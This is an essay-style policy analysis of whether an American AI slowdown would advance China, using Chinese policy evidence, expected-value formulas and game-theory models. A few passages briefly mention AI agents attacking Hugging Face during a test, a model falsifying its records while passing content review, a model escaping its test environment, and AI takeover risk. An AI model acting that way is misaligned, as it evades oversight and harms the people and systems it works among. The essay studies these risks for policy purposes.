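Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at the Brookings Institution, is the best-known advocate of the view that Beijing mainly wants to put AI to use. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries and services, much as electricity or the internet did, and that they are not aiming for AGI.

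The government's main program, AI Plus, fits this description. Its founding document, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), lists six fields for AI, including science, industry, consumption and public governance. It sets targets for use, with smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

State funding reflects the same priorities. Robotics is a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, and local governments have helped set up labs where people operate robots to produce training data. Graylin and colleagues report that Beijing judges regional leaders by jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A provincial leader therefore has more to gain from a robot factory than from a model that scores slightly higher on a test.

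China's one crash program is for chips. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the American controls. It is hard to tell from this program whether China wants AI in every factory or superintelligence, because plentiful chips would help with either goal.

If Chan is right, a US slowdown would give Beijing little reason to speed up or slow down. The companies that want AGI would carry on unless the government stopped them, so premise 2 would still hold. But the more frightening forecast, that China would speed up to take advantage of the slowdown, would lose much of its support.

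The one serious weakness in Chan's evidence is that what Chinese companies and researchers choose during a shortage may be a poor guide to what they would do after it. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to policy and partly to shortages of chips and money. Qian suspects that the chip shortage has also influenced what Chinese researchers believe, because a company with few chips has good reason to prefer a theory of AGI in which chips matter less.

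### Signs of caution

Xi said on his visit to Washington in September that AI must stay under human control, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, SCSP, 2026). He had made similar remarks in a speech in Shanghai in July. Graylin and colleagues report that a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

Lee also lists some stronger evidence. The latest risk framework from China's internet regulator includes loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats. Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own framework for frontier risks, with "yellow lines" and "red lines". Chinese academics have joined international statements on AI safety. Zhipu signed international safety commitments in 2024, and other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results.

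Chinese state media sometimes also make this argument. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, wrote in the Global Times that declaring a winner would not make shared AI risks disappear. Katzke and Futerman could agree with that claim, but Chen used it to criticize American talk of a race and did not propose that China slow down.

Chinese officials know the argument about losing control, and some researchers accept it. But Lee thinks these researchers have far less authority than the ministries responsible for security and industry. In Shanghai, Graylin found that frontier laboratories mostly treated safety as obeying government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

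China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described six kinds of risk from AI in an essay published the day after Amodei's first essay. The first was the political risk that hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumors and stir up conflict. The others were cyberattacks, espionage, foreign monopolies on technology, strain on social order and the law, and changes in warfare. None of the six was AI escaping human control. According to 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, Chen cited Claude Mythos as a sign that hacking had entered a new stage.

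China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister's remedies included a platform to monitor risks, specific AI laws and more research on chips and software. None of these would slow Chinese AI much, and better chips would speed it up. His fear of American models that can hack also gives him a reason to want China to have its own.

Many people in Beijing may trust the state to deal with a rogue system. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, describes the likely response as shutting the system down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. A government that confident has little reason to accept a slowdown. But officials can shut a system down only if they notice the problem, which OpenAI failed to do in July. An internet blackout in China also wouldn't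 affect copies of Chinese open-weight models running elsewhere.

### Content control and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* makes it easy to misread official statements. It covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. An official who promises *anquan* in AI may be thinking of runaway systems, foreign hackers or political dissent. Lee sees a similar ambiguity in Xi's phrase "human control", which doesn't specify whose control he means.

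China's government sometimes slows its AI industry for the sake of other goals. Models must pass official safety and content reviews before release, and developers told Graylin that existing constraints were already a burden. A company that breaks the rules on politically sensitive content can put its future business at risk. Beijing has also restricted imports of American chips that Chinese AI companies wanted, partly to protect Chinese chipmakers.

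But these rules were built to review what a finished model tells the public, whereas loss of control concerns what a model does, sometimes long before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review of the finished product would have come too late. A model could also refuse every forbidden question and still falsify its records. Hajdari adds that the Chinese reviews do not cover changes made to a model after its release.

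Fear of disorder can lead a government to want more AI, since better models would help it find fake videos and watch for unrest, while a government afraid of losing control of the models themselves has a reason to slow down. China's strict censorship reflects a fear of disorder, so it isn't a sign that China would join a slowdown.

The content rules could still make a Chinese slowdown easier to carry out, because a regulator that can hold back a model over its output could also do so over its capabilities. The regulator would need new tests and people who understand them, but the companies are already used to waiting for permission. If Xi came to share Amodei's fears, China might be able to slow down quickly.

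### A slowdown from choice or from lack of chips

Chinese AI may slow down in 2027 without anyone in Beijing deciding that it should. Moonshot's and Z.ai's delays suggest that American chip rules and tighter limits on distillation can cause a slowdown that looks like restraint. If Moonshot takes a year to release its next major model, an observer in Washington can't tell from the release date whether the company was being careful or waiting for chips.

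Whether China had slowed by choice or for lack of chips would matter most when the shortage ended. Companies that had only run short would use new chips as soon as they arrived, even though a government that had chosen to slow down would still have its reasons. Graylin and colleagues cite congressional projections that China could make its own equivalent of Nvidia's H200 by 2028. If the United States had by then extended its own slowdown because China seemed to be matching it, Chinese companies that had never promised to slow down could speed up.

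A slowdown caused by scarcity also does less for safety. Several people in Chinese AI told Graylin that laboratories short of chips test their models less thoroughly, and that Washington would supply more chips if it cared about safety. They have an interest in saying so, and nothing would make a laboratory spend extra chips on tests instead of a bigger model. But their claim about testing is plausible, because Hajdari also reports that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability.

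Beijing's decision to restrict H200 imports is the nearest thing to an experiment on this question, because China chose to give up computing power. But it did so partly to help its own chip industry, so that it would have more computing power later. The decision is evidence against China racing at full speed in 2026, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders want AI to develop more slowly.

### What would tell the three views apart

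Decisions that require China to give something up are better evidence of its intentions than speeches. In February, Chan proposed three signs of a race to AGI: Beijing would import as many advanced chips as it could, gather its computing power in one place, and stop publishing its best models. The table also lists the signs one would expect from a government that mainly wanted adoption, or from one that feared losing control.

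| Decision | If China is racing | If it mainly wants adoption | If it fears losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | Buys all it can get | Balances imports against its own chipmakers | Reserves some for safety tests |
| Computing power | Takes it from companies and pools it | Spreads it across companies and regions | Limits the largest training runs |
| Open-weight models | Keeps the best ones secret | Keeps publishing them | Tests for dangerous abilities before publishing |
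| Reviews before release | Waives them for leading laboratories | Keeps checking content | Also checks for hacking and escape |
| Response to an American slowdown | Puts more money and chips into training | Changes little | Sets limits of its own |

By Chan's signs, China was not sprinting in early 2026. It was cautious about importing chips, Alibaba and Tencent kept their own data centers, and leading laboratories published their strongest models. The last sign may have changed by July, when Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering export controls on advanced AI models. But laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing. They may not have known about the plan, officials may have disagreed about it, or it may have been narrower than the reports suggested.

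Even if Beijing did restrict open-weight models, that alone would not show whether it was racing or worried about safety. It could be trying to keep rivals from learning from the models or to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. The laboratories' later conduct would be better evidence. Training larger models in secret would suggest a race. If a regulator delayed a profitable model because the model had escaped its test environment, that would be stronger evidence of caution than anything Xi has said.

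An American slowdown would test the three views, but Moonshot's major models have come about six months apart, so Washington might wait half a year to learn from new releases whether China had sped up. Chip purchases and data center construction would give an earlier warning.

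## How much worse a Chinese lead would be than the risks of racing

Even if an American slowdown would make China more likely to take the lead, that is a reason to keep racing only if premise 5 is true and a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the slowdown reduces. Few people in the debate deny that Americans are freer than Chinese citizens. It is much harder to say how much extra risk of a catastrophe that would kill Americans and Chinese alike is worth accepting to keep the Chinese government from having the strongest AI.

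People fear a Chinese lead for different reasons. In the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, one participant attributed about two fifths of the harm to a higher risk that misaligned AI takes over, and three fifths to a worse future if it doesn't. Another had heard the same people give different main reasons depending on whom they were talking to. The reason matters because better safety work in Chinese laboratories would reduce the risk of an AI takeover without making the Chinese government any less repressive.

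### Repression without human helpers

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how the Chinese government already uses AI to control its citizens. Police and prisons use it, and Beijing is pushing courts to let it recommend judgments and sentences. Censorship software deletes banned material within seconds. The state is also paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of monitoring and controlling what people communicate in those languages. Commercial developers have little reason to build such models for so few customers.

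The study concentrates on areas where these uses were growing fastest, so it doesn't describe Chinese AI in general. But it draws on procurement documents and job postings, which are better evidence than speeches. More than 100 of the postings were for online censors, because the software still lacks a human reviewer's political and cultural judgment.

In a January 2026 essay quoted in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Amodei argued that autocracies have always needed humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An AI police force might have no such limits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me".

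### How one-party rule could become permanent

Dictatorships often fall because their own supporters desert them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AIs serving a dictator would be much easier to keep loyal than human supporters, and that AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters. A government protected in this way might last extremely long if no rival state were left. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also argues that persuasive AI and autonomous weapons could help a small group keep control, perhaps permanently.

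Such a regime would also make its own mistakes permanent. The overview gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have noticed. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) applies this worry to the Chinese Communist Party. OscarD tentatively expects that most people would live fairly well under the Party's rule, but that the world would miss most of what it could have become, because a few powerful leaders are bad at taking strange new moral ideas seriously. OscarD blames the political system rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more liberal.

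Mistakes in building AI might also be harder to correct if China led. One commentator on existential risk, citing the Chinese Communist Party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID, thought the world would be less likely to hear about near-disasters in Chinese laboratories. American voters, courts and journalists can at least put pressure on a reckless project, although by September 2026 they had not moved Congress to act.

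However, permanent rule would require a great deal to go right for Beijing. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they can't threaten an autonomous AI agent into obedience and because automation will leave them with many redundant, disaffected citizens. This is little comfort if nobody else could control such an AI either. But it means the Party could rule forever through AI only if somebody had solved the alignment problem. So the harder someone thinks alignment is, the less likely they should think lasting Chinese rule is.

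Democracies can fail too. In an Effective Altruism Forum debate, *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to ...*, a Hong Kong Chinese commenter calculated that a system with a 99% chance of surviving each period has over a 99% chance of failing within 459 periods. The same arithmetic applies to a dictatorship, unless AI reduces its chance of failing to almost nothing.

### Taiwan and other countries

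Outside China, Taiwan probably has the most to lose from a Chinese lead. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) scores countries from 0 to 1 on elections, civil liberties and limits on government power. Taiwan scores 0.70, and Hong Kong, which Beijing controls, scores 0.14. Hong Kong was never fully democratic, but the gap gives some idea of what Taiwan could lose if AI gave China enough of a military advantage to conquer or intimidate it. Beijing might also help other governments control their people, since China is already the largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues.

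Still, a government can be brutal at home without trying to rule other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the Party's use of AI. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum debate preferred an American lead because China has so little respect for personal freedom, citing the one-child policy and pandemic lockdowns, but also thought China had been less of a warmonger than the United States in recent decades. That record is some evidence of restraint, though China faced a stronger opponent during that time.

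A lead can also fall far short of domination. Another participant in the existential risk discussion argues that a policy more often affects whether China gets AGI six to twelve months after the United States or only three to six, and rarely decides which of the two countries gets it. Even if China came first by a few months, the United States would soon have similar systems, and it would have nuclear weapons throughout. China might use those months to threaten Taiwan, but it could hardly take over the American government.

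### Whether American control would be safe

In an April 2025 LessWrong post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. asked readers why they expected AGI under the American government to be better, and what life would be like for someone who was a citizen of neither country.

Several readers who replied questioned, as Katzke and Futerman do, whether American democracy would survive such a technology. One thought that earlier American governments might have kept behaving democratically out of bureaucratic inertia, but that the current one was much more willing to test the limits of its power.

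The strongest reply in favor of the United States was that its government aims to protect human rights and can change when the public's beliefs do, though the person who wrote it doubted that this was still true. Readers also disagreed about how each country would treat foreigners. One feared that Americans would impose their values everywhere because they consider them universal. Another pointed out that the United States had mostly let other countries go their own way, even when it had extreme military dominance.

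The democracy scores support some of this pessimism. The United States' score fell to 0.57 in 2025, ranking it 51st in the world, and the country lost the report's classification as a liberal democracy after more than 50 years. Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third that year. But China is in the lowest tenth of countries, with a score below 0.1, and American elections have so far remained stable. The gap between the two countries has narrowed but is still very large. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the present American government is the one that matters, and voters would have little time to replace it.

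Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing or military use, including license plate readers in the United States and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. They repeatedly found the same dangers in democracies and autocracies, such as staff who ignored the rules on human oversight, although they had expected the dangers to differ. The study suggests that a democracy's AI needs strong safeguards as well. It doesn't show that American surveillance is as bad as Chinese surveillance, because it didn't compare how many people each system harmed.

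Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks democracies should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He warns about tools such as mass surveillance and personalized propaganda. His case for an American lead is weaker if American governments ignore that advice.

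### Abundance and the motive for repression

A more cheerful reason to think the difference small is Alexander's prediction that superintelligence would create more than enough wealth for everyone. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he also argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared they would revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled an obedient superintelligence. He admits that this assumes a ruler who is not a sadist, but thinks Xi meets that low standard. Alexander would therefore not accept a lower chance of survival to get a different ruler.

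OscarD partly agrees, since a Party that could stop any violent uprising with tiny drones might not need to police what people say. But OscarD also notes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when secure, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything.

The argument also applies only once the ruler is completely secure. Before then, the Party might have AI good enough to find every dissenter but still fear a revolt, which would be worse than the situation in China today. If AI stayed at that level for decades or never passed it, abundance would come too late for many people. Alexander himself wrote in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the more important AI is, the more important it is for the free world to get it first.

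### The break-even calculation

Comparing a Chinese lead with a catastrophe requires a common scale. Let a catastrophe be worth 0, survival with an American lead 1, and survival with a Chinese lead *v*. If *v* is 0.9, a Chinese-led world is nine tenths as valuable as an American-led one. In their example of a rational race, Katzke and Futerman assumed that *v* is 0, which makes a Chinese-led world as bad as the catastrophe.

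If a policy brings a risk *p* of catastrophe and a chance *c* of a Chinese lead, its value is

(1 − p)(1 − c(1 − v))

Here 1 − *p* is the chance of survival, and the rest of the expression is the average value of the world that survives. In an invented example, racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance of a Chinese lead. Slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe to 15% but raises the chance of a Chinese lead to 30%.

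| Outcome | If the United States races | If it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 15% |
| Survival with an American lead | 72% | 59.5% |
| Survival with a Chinese lead | 8% | 25.5% |

Slowing down makes survival with a Chinese lead 17.5 percentage points more likely and survival with an American lead 12.5 points less likely. Slowing down is therefore the better policy if 17.5 × *v* is more than 12.5, or *v* is above about 0.71. Someone who puts *v* at 0.9 would favor slowing down, which is then worth 0.82 compared with 0.79 for racing, while someone who puts it at 0.5 would favor racing, which is then worth 0.76 compared with 0.72 for slowing down.

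### The numbers that decide the matter

Changing one or two of the assumptions can move the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Slowing is better if *v* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Slowing cuts the catastrophe risk only to 18% | 0.88 |
| Slowing cuts the catastrophe risk to 10% | 0.47 |
| Slowing raises the chance of a Chinese lead only to 20% | 0.44 |
| Slowing raises the chance of a Chinese lead to 50% | 0.86 |
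| Racing leaves no chance of a Chinese lead | 0.80 |
| Racing leaves a 20% chance of a Chinese lead | 0.47 |
| Catastrophe risks are 10% with racing and 7.5% with slowing | 0.87 |
| Catastrophe risks are 50% with racing and 45% with slowing | 0.57 |

The result depends mostly on how much a slowdown reduces the risk and how much it raises the chance of a Chinese lead. The overall level of danger matters less than people tend to assume. A pessimist who thinks slowing would cut the risk from 60% to 59% needs a *v* above 0.88 to support slowing, while an optimist who thinks it would cut the risk from 10% to 5% needs a *v* above only 0.74. So two people can disagree completely about how dangerous AI is and still agree about whether to slow down, and when they disagree, the pessimist may be the one who prefers to race.

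If slowing raised the chance of a Chinese lead only from 10% to 15%, it would be the better policy even for someone who thought a Chinese lead as bad as extinction. Parrack's version of pacing, in which American laboratories keep doing at least as much research as Chinese ones, might keep the increase close to that small, but a long unilateral pause probably would not. Estimates of how long China would take to catch up therefore affect the answer at least as much as opinions about the Party do.

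Nobody has measured how much a slowdown reduces the risk of catastrophe. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, *p* would not change, and the case for slowing would fail at any *v* below 1.

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, 2024) used a more elaborate calculation and narrowly favored racing, by 0.75 to 0.72. It valued an American-led future after a race at 0.95 and a Chinese-led one at 0.80, on a scale where 1 stood for success by an international project. That makes *v* about 0.84, which would favor slowing in the example above. Racing still scored higher because the alternative was to leave the field to China entirely. The model also treated the two countries' dates for building transformative AI as independent, so the United States won the race only slightly more than half the time despite starting about a year ahead. A higher American chance of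 winning would have strengthened the case for racing. But the calculation compares racing with giving up the race, so it is weak evidence about going somewhat slower.

### If Chinese developers are more or less careful

The formula assumes that the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever leads. If an American-led project has risk *a* and a Chinese-led one has risk *b*, a policy is worth

(1 − c)(1 − a) + c(1 − b)v

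In the example, *a* is 20% with racing and 15% with slowing. The table shows what happens for different values of *b*.

| Risk in a Chinese-led project | Slowing is better if *v* is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 |
| Same as in an American-led project | 0.71 |
| 22% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.89 |
| 30% if the United States races, 20% if it slows | 0.74 |
| Over 37.5% | No value up to 1 |

If a Chinese-led project had a risk above 37.5%, racing would be better even for someone who thought the two countries would use AI equally well. OscarD expects Chinese developers to be less careful than American ones, because fewer people in China study the risks of misaligned superintelligence and a narrow Chinese lead would leave both countries racing recklessly. But a Chinese project in the lead would probably be under central control, which might reduce competition among Chinese developers. Someone replying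 to Tomás B. suggested that autocrats might also restrict AI more, because they fear any opposition. This is plausible, though officials afraid to report bad news could undo much of that caution.

Another reply depends on how much safer an American project would be. If the risk were 15% in the United States and 22% in China, an all-out effort to help America win could do more harm than good by raising both figures. If racing pushed the American risk above 22%, the entire safety advantage would be gone. The fifth row of the table shows the reverse effect. If American restraint made Chinese developers more careful too, the case for slowing would regain most of the strength it had lost.

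### Outside the formula

War could change the result in either direction. Suppose a war would be as bad as the catastrophe. If racing added three points to *p* by provoking a Chinese attack, the break-even value in the original example would fall from 0.71 to 0.55. If slowing added the three points instead, perhaps because China became confident enough to attack Taiwan, the break-even value would rise to 0.88. OscarD finds the connection between an AI lead and war murky, because a country far behind might give up or become desperate. A three-point difference is well within that uncertainty.

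The formula also treats every Chinese lead as equally bad. Suppose that lasting Chinese domination of the world would be worth 0.1, and that a limited lead that left the United States independent would be worth 0.95. If one Chinese lead in five became lasting domination, *v* would average 0.78, and slowing would be better in the original example. If two in five did, *v* would average 0.61, and racing would be better. The choice switches at a little over one in four. A person can therefore regard domination by Beijing as almost as bad as extinction and still favor slowing, as long as they doubt that a Chinese lead would often result in domination.

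The value of an American lead isn't 1 for everyone, either. An American who expects to keep the right to vote may put *v* very low, and so may someone in Taiwan. A person in a country that neither government treats well might see little difference between the two, and would still die in a catastrophe that American policy made more likely. Because *v* is the value of a Chinese-led world relative to an American-led one, it rises if American institutions decay, even if nothing in China improves.

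Beliefs about *v* can also affect *p*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that gain speed in a race to build AI by giving up safety. It calls each team's dislike of a rival's success "enmity", which equals 1 − *v*. In one case, two teams know nothing about either side's ability, and abandoning all precautions gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill. If each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster is 50%. If each values it at a quarter of its own success, the risk falls to 33%, and if each values it at half, neither cuts corners. The exact numbers depend on a very simple model, but it gives a reason to be careful with frightening predictions about the other side's victory, since they can make a disaster more likely even when they are partly true.

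The deepest disagreement is about how bad extinction is compared with lasting tyranny. Someone who thinks mainly of people alive today may put *v* close to 1, because most of them would rather live under the Party than die. niplav would not give up a tenth of a lifespan to avoid life in China as it is now. Someone who thinks mainly of the distant future may put *v* near 0 even if everyone under Chinese rule lived comfortably, because OscarD may be right that a fairly good future falls astronomically short of the best one. Those who fear permanent mass suffering would make *v* negative. If *v* is −1, racing in the original example is worth 0.64 and slowing is worth 0.34.

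Much of this disagreement depends on whether Chinese rule would ever end. Suppose a repressive world government reduced the value of life to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The next thousand years would keep 96% of their value if that government fell after 50 years and the world then recovered fully, but 20% if it lasted the whole time.

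## Whether both countries would gain from restraint

The Chinese government makes its choices about AI partly according to what it expects the United States to do. Comparing racing with slowing down by the chance of a Chinese lead leaves this out, because it treats China's behavior only as something to forecast. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when two governments in this position would both hold back and when both would race.

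### Three games

Suppose the United States and China each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or show restraint in developing AI. Each country ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the tables, the American ranking comes first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country's favorite outcome is to race while the other holds back.

| | China restrains | China races |
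|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

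The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. The two best outcomes change places.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both race. Which one occurs depends on whether the countries trust each other.

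Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. The worst outcome for each driver is a crash, and the second worst is being the only one to swerve. The prisoner's dilemma reverses that order, so cooperating alone is worse than mutual defection.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

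Each country would rather give way than have both race, so in equilibrium one races and the other gives way. A country therefore gains by convincing the other that it will never stop.

People who make the China objection usually assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, also models races for better AI this way. If they are right, an agreement would need penalties strong enough to make each country prefer restraint. In a stag hunt, the objection is still right that the United States should race if China is certain to, but wrong that an agreement would be hopeless. Of the three games, chicken is the only one in which the United States would do better to hold back while China raced.

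### The beliefs behind each game

A LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how dangerous AI must be for a stag hunt. If neither country builds superintelligence, nothing changes for either. If one wins the race, it gains *W* and the other loses the same amount. But there is a probability *q* that the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both countries *D*. A country that races alone can then expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is worse than the zero it gets from joint restraint when

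q > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10% is enough for deterrence to work. If it is 99 times as bad, a risk above 1% is enough. The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written on social media that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. By this formula, he would be right only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

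The harm of losing the race doesn't appear in the formula, because a country whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing. But it affects how sure a country must be that its rival will show restraint. Suppose *q* is 15% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The United States should show restraint if it is more than 63% sure that China will. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it has to be more than 77% sure.

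The post's model can't produce a game of Chicken, because the risk of catastrophe is no higher when both countries race than when only one does. In the next table, the risk can be higher when both race. The payoffs are 1 for winning, −1 for losing, −9 for a catastrophe and 0 for joint restraint.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Value of racing alone | Value of yielding | Value if both race | Game |
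|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 20% | −0.5 | −2.2 | −1.8 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 20% | 0.5 | −1.4 | −1.8 | Chicken |
| 15% | 30% | −0.5 | −2.2 | −2.7 | Each restrains whatever the other does |

The race looks like a prisoner's dilemma to someone who thinks the risk is small compared with the prize, and like a stag hunt to someone who thinks even an unhurried project would probably be too dangerous. It looks like chicken to someone who thinks one project without rivals would be fairly safe but a contest would not.

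The gain from racing also depends on how much racing improves a country's chances of reaching AGI first. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call the value of arriving first *A*, the value of arriving second *B*, and the shared harm from a rushed AGI *c*. If one country holds back while the other races, it still has a chance *x* of arriving first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*, and otherwise a coordination game like the stag hunt. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, joint restraint is stable only if *c* exceeds 2. If *x* is 40%, *c* has to exceed only 0.8.

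### Cutting precautions to win

A developer can drop a few precautions at a time rather than choose between full speed and a halt. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's score is its skill minus its level of safety, which runs from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety. Each team wants the winner to be careful, but can improve its own chance of winning by being slightly less careful.

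Their most surprising result is that teams can become more dangerous when they learn more about one another. The table shows their formulas applied to two teams. It gives differences in skill relative to what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. An enmity of 1 again means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| Enmity | Largest difference in skill | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own skill | Risk if both know both |
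|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Less hostile teams do better when they know each other's skill than when each knows only its own. More competitors usually make matters worse. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the second row becomes 60%.

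In that model, the project with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a better project is more likely to win but not certain to. In this version, countries have less reason to cut precautions for a small advantage. Being open about capabilities is also safer than keeping them secret, except in races where a slight lead nearly guarantees victory.

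Their historical examples show how this might work. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would give up, but the Americans couldn't see how few missiles he had, and they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, launched the same year as the boast, was a public success by a close rival and started the space race. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race among its neighbors. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers could choose ones that fit.

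American and Chinese released models are only months apart, and anyone can compare their scores. This situation resembles the space race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues count among the dangerous cases. Whether more openness would help depends on how decisive a small lead is. If AI that improves itself could turn a six-month lead into lasting dominance, learning that the other side is close could make both countries more reckless.

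Emery-Xu and colleagues consider what happens if the loser's project can cause a disaster too. Each country then gets less benefit from its own care, because the other's carelessness can undo it. In the most hostile case, when both projects matter equally, this can halve the precautions they take.

### Payoffs that favor restraint

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the assumptions of people who favor racing and revise them in three steps. Under the final set of assumptions, both countries do best by holding back.

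| Step in the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than they admit | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is a stag hunt, the kind of game that Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, but they base that order on arguments, not measurements. Their point about danger isn't enough to change the game, because in the second row each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. The game becomes a stag hunt only after they also add the benefits of cooperation and doubt that a winner could dominate.

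They could have given the danger more weight. They lower only the value of both countries racing, though a country racing alone can also lose control of its AI. They also acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If they had set the value of both racing below zero for that reason, the second row would be a game of chicken, and in the last row each country would choose restraint whatever the other did.

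### When self-interest would lead to a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country that cares only about its own interests would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a country that pauses takes no risk. One that races has a better chance of winning, but a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing control costs both countries *C*. A country prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

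C ≥ (W / r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))(1 − P) − 1

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all), *r* is the 15% risk, and *P* is the country's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Fear of losing control therefore has to be high compared with the value of winning. A smaller winner's advantage lowers that threshold, and the researchers find that moderate uncertainty also makes a pause easier to sustain.

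The table gives the values of *C* that lead to each outcome if the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
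| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

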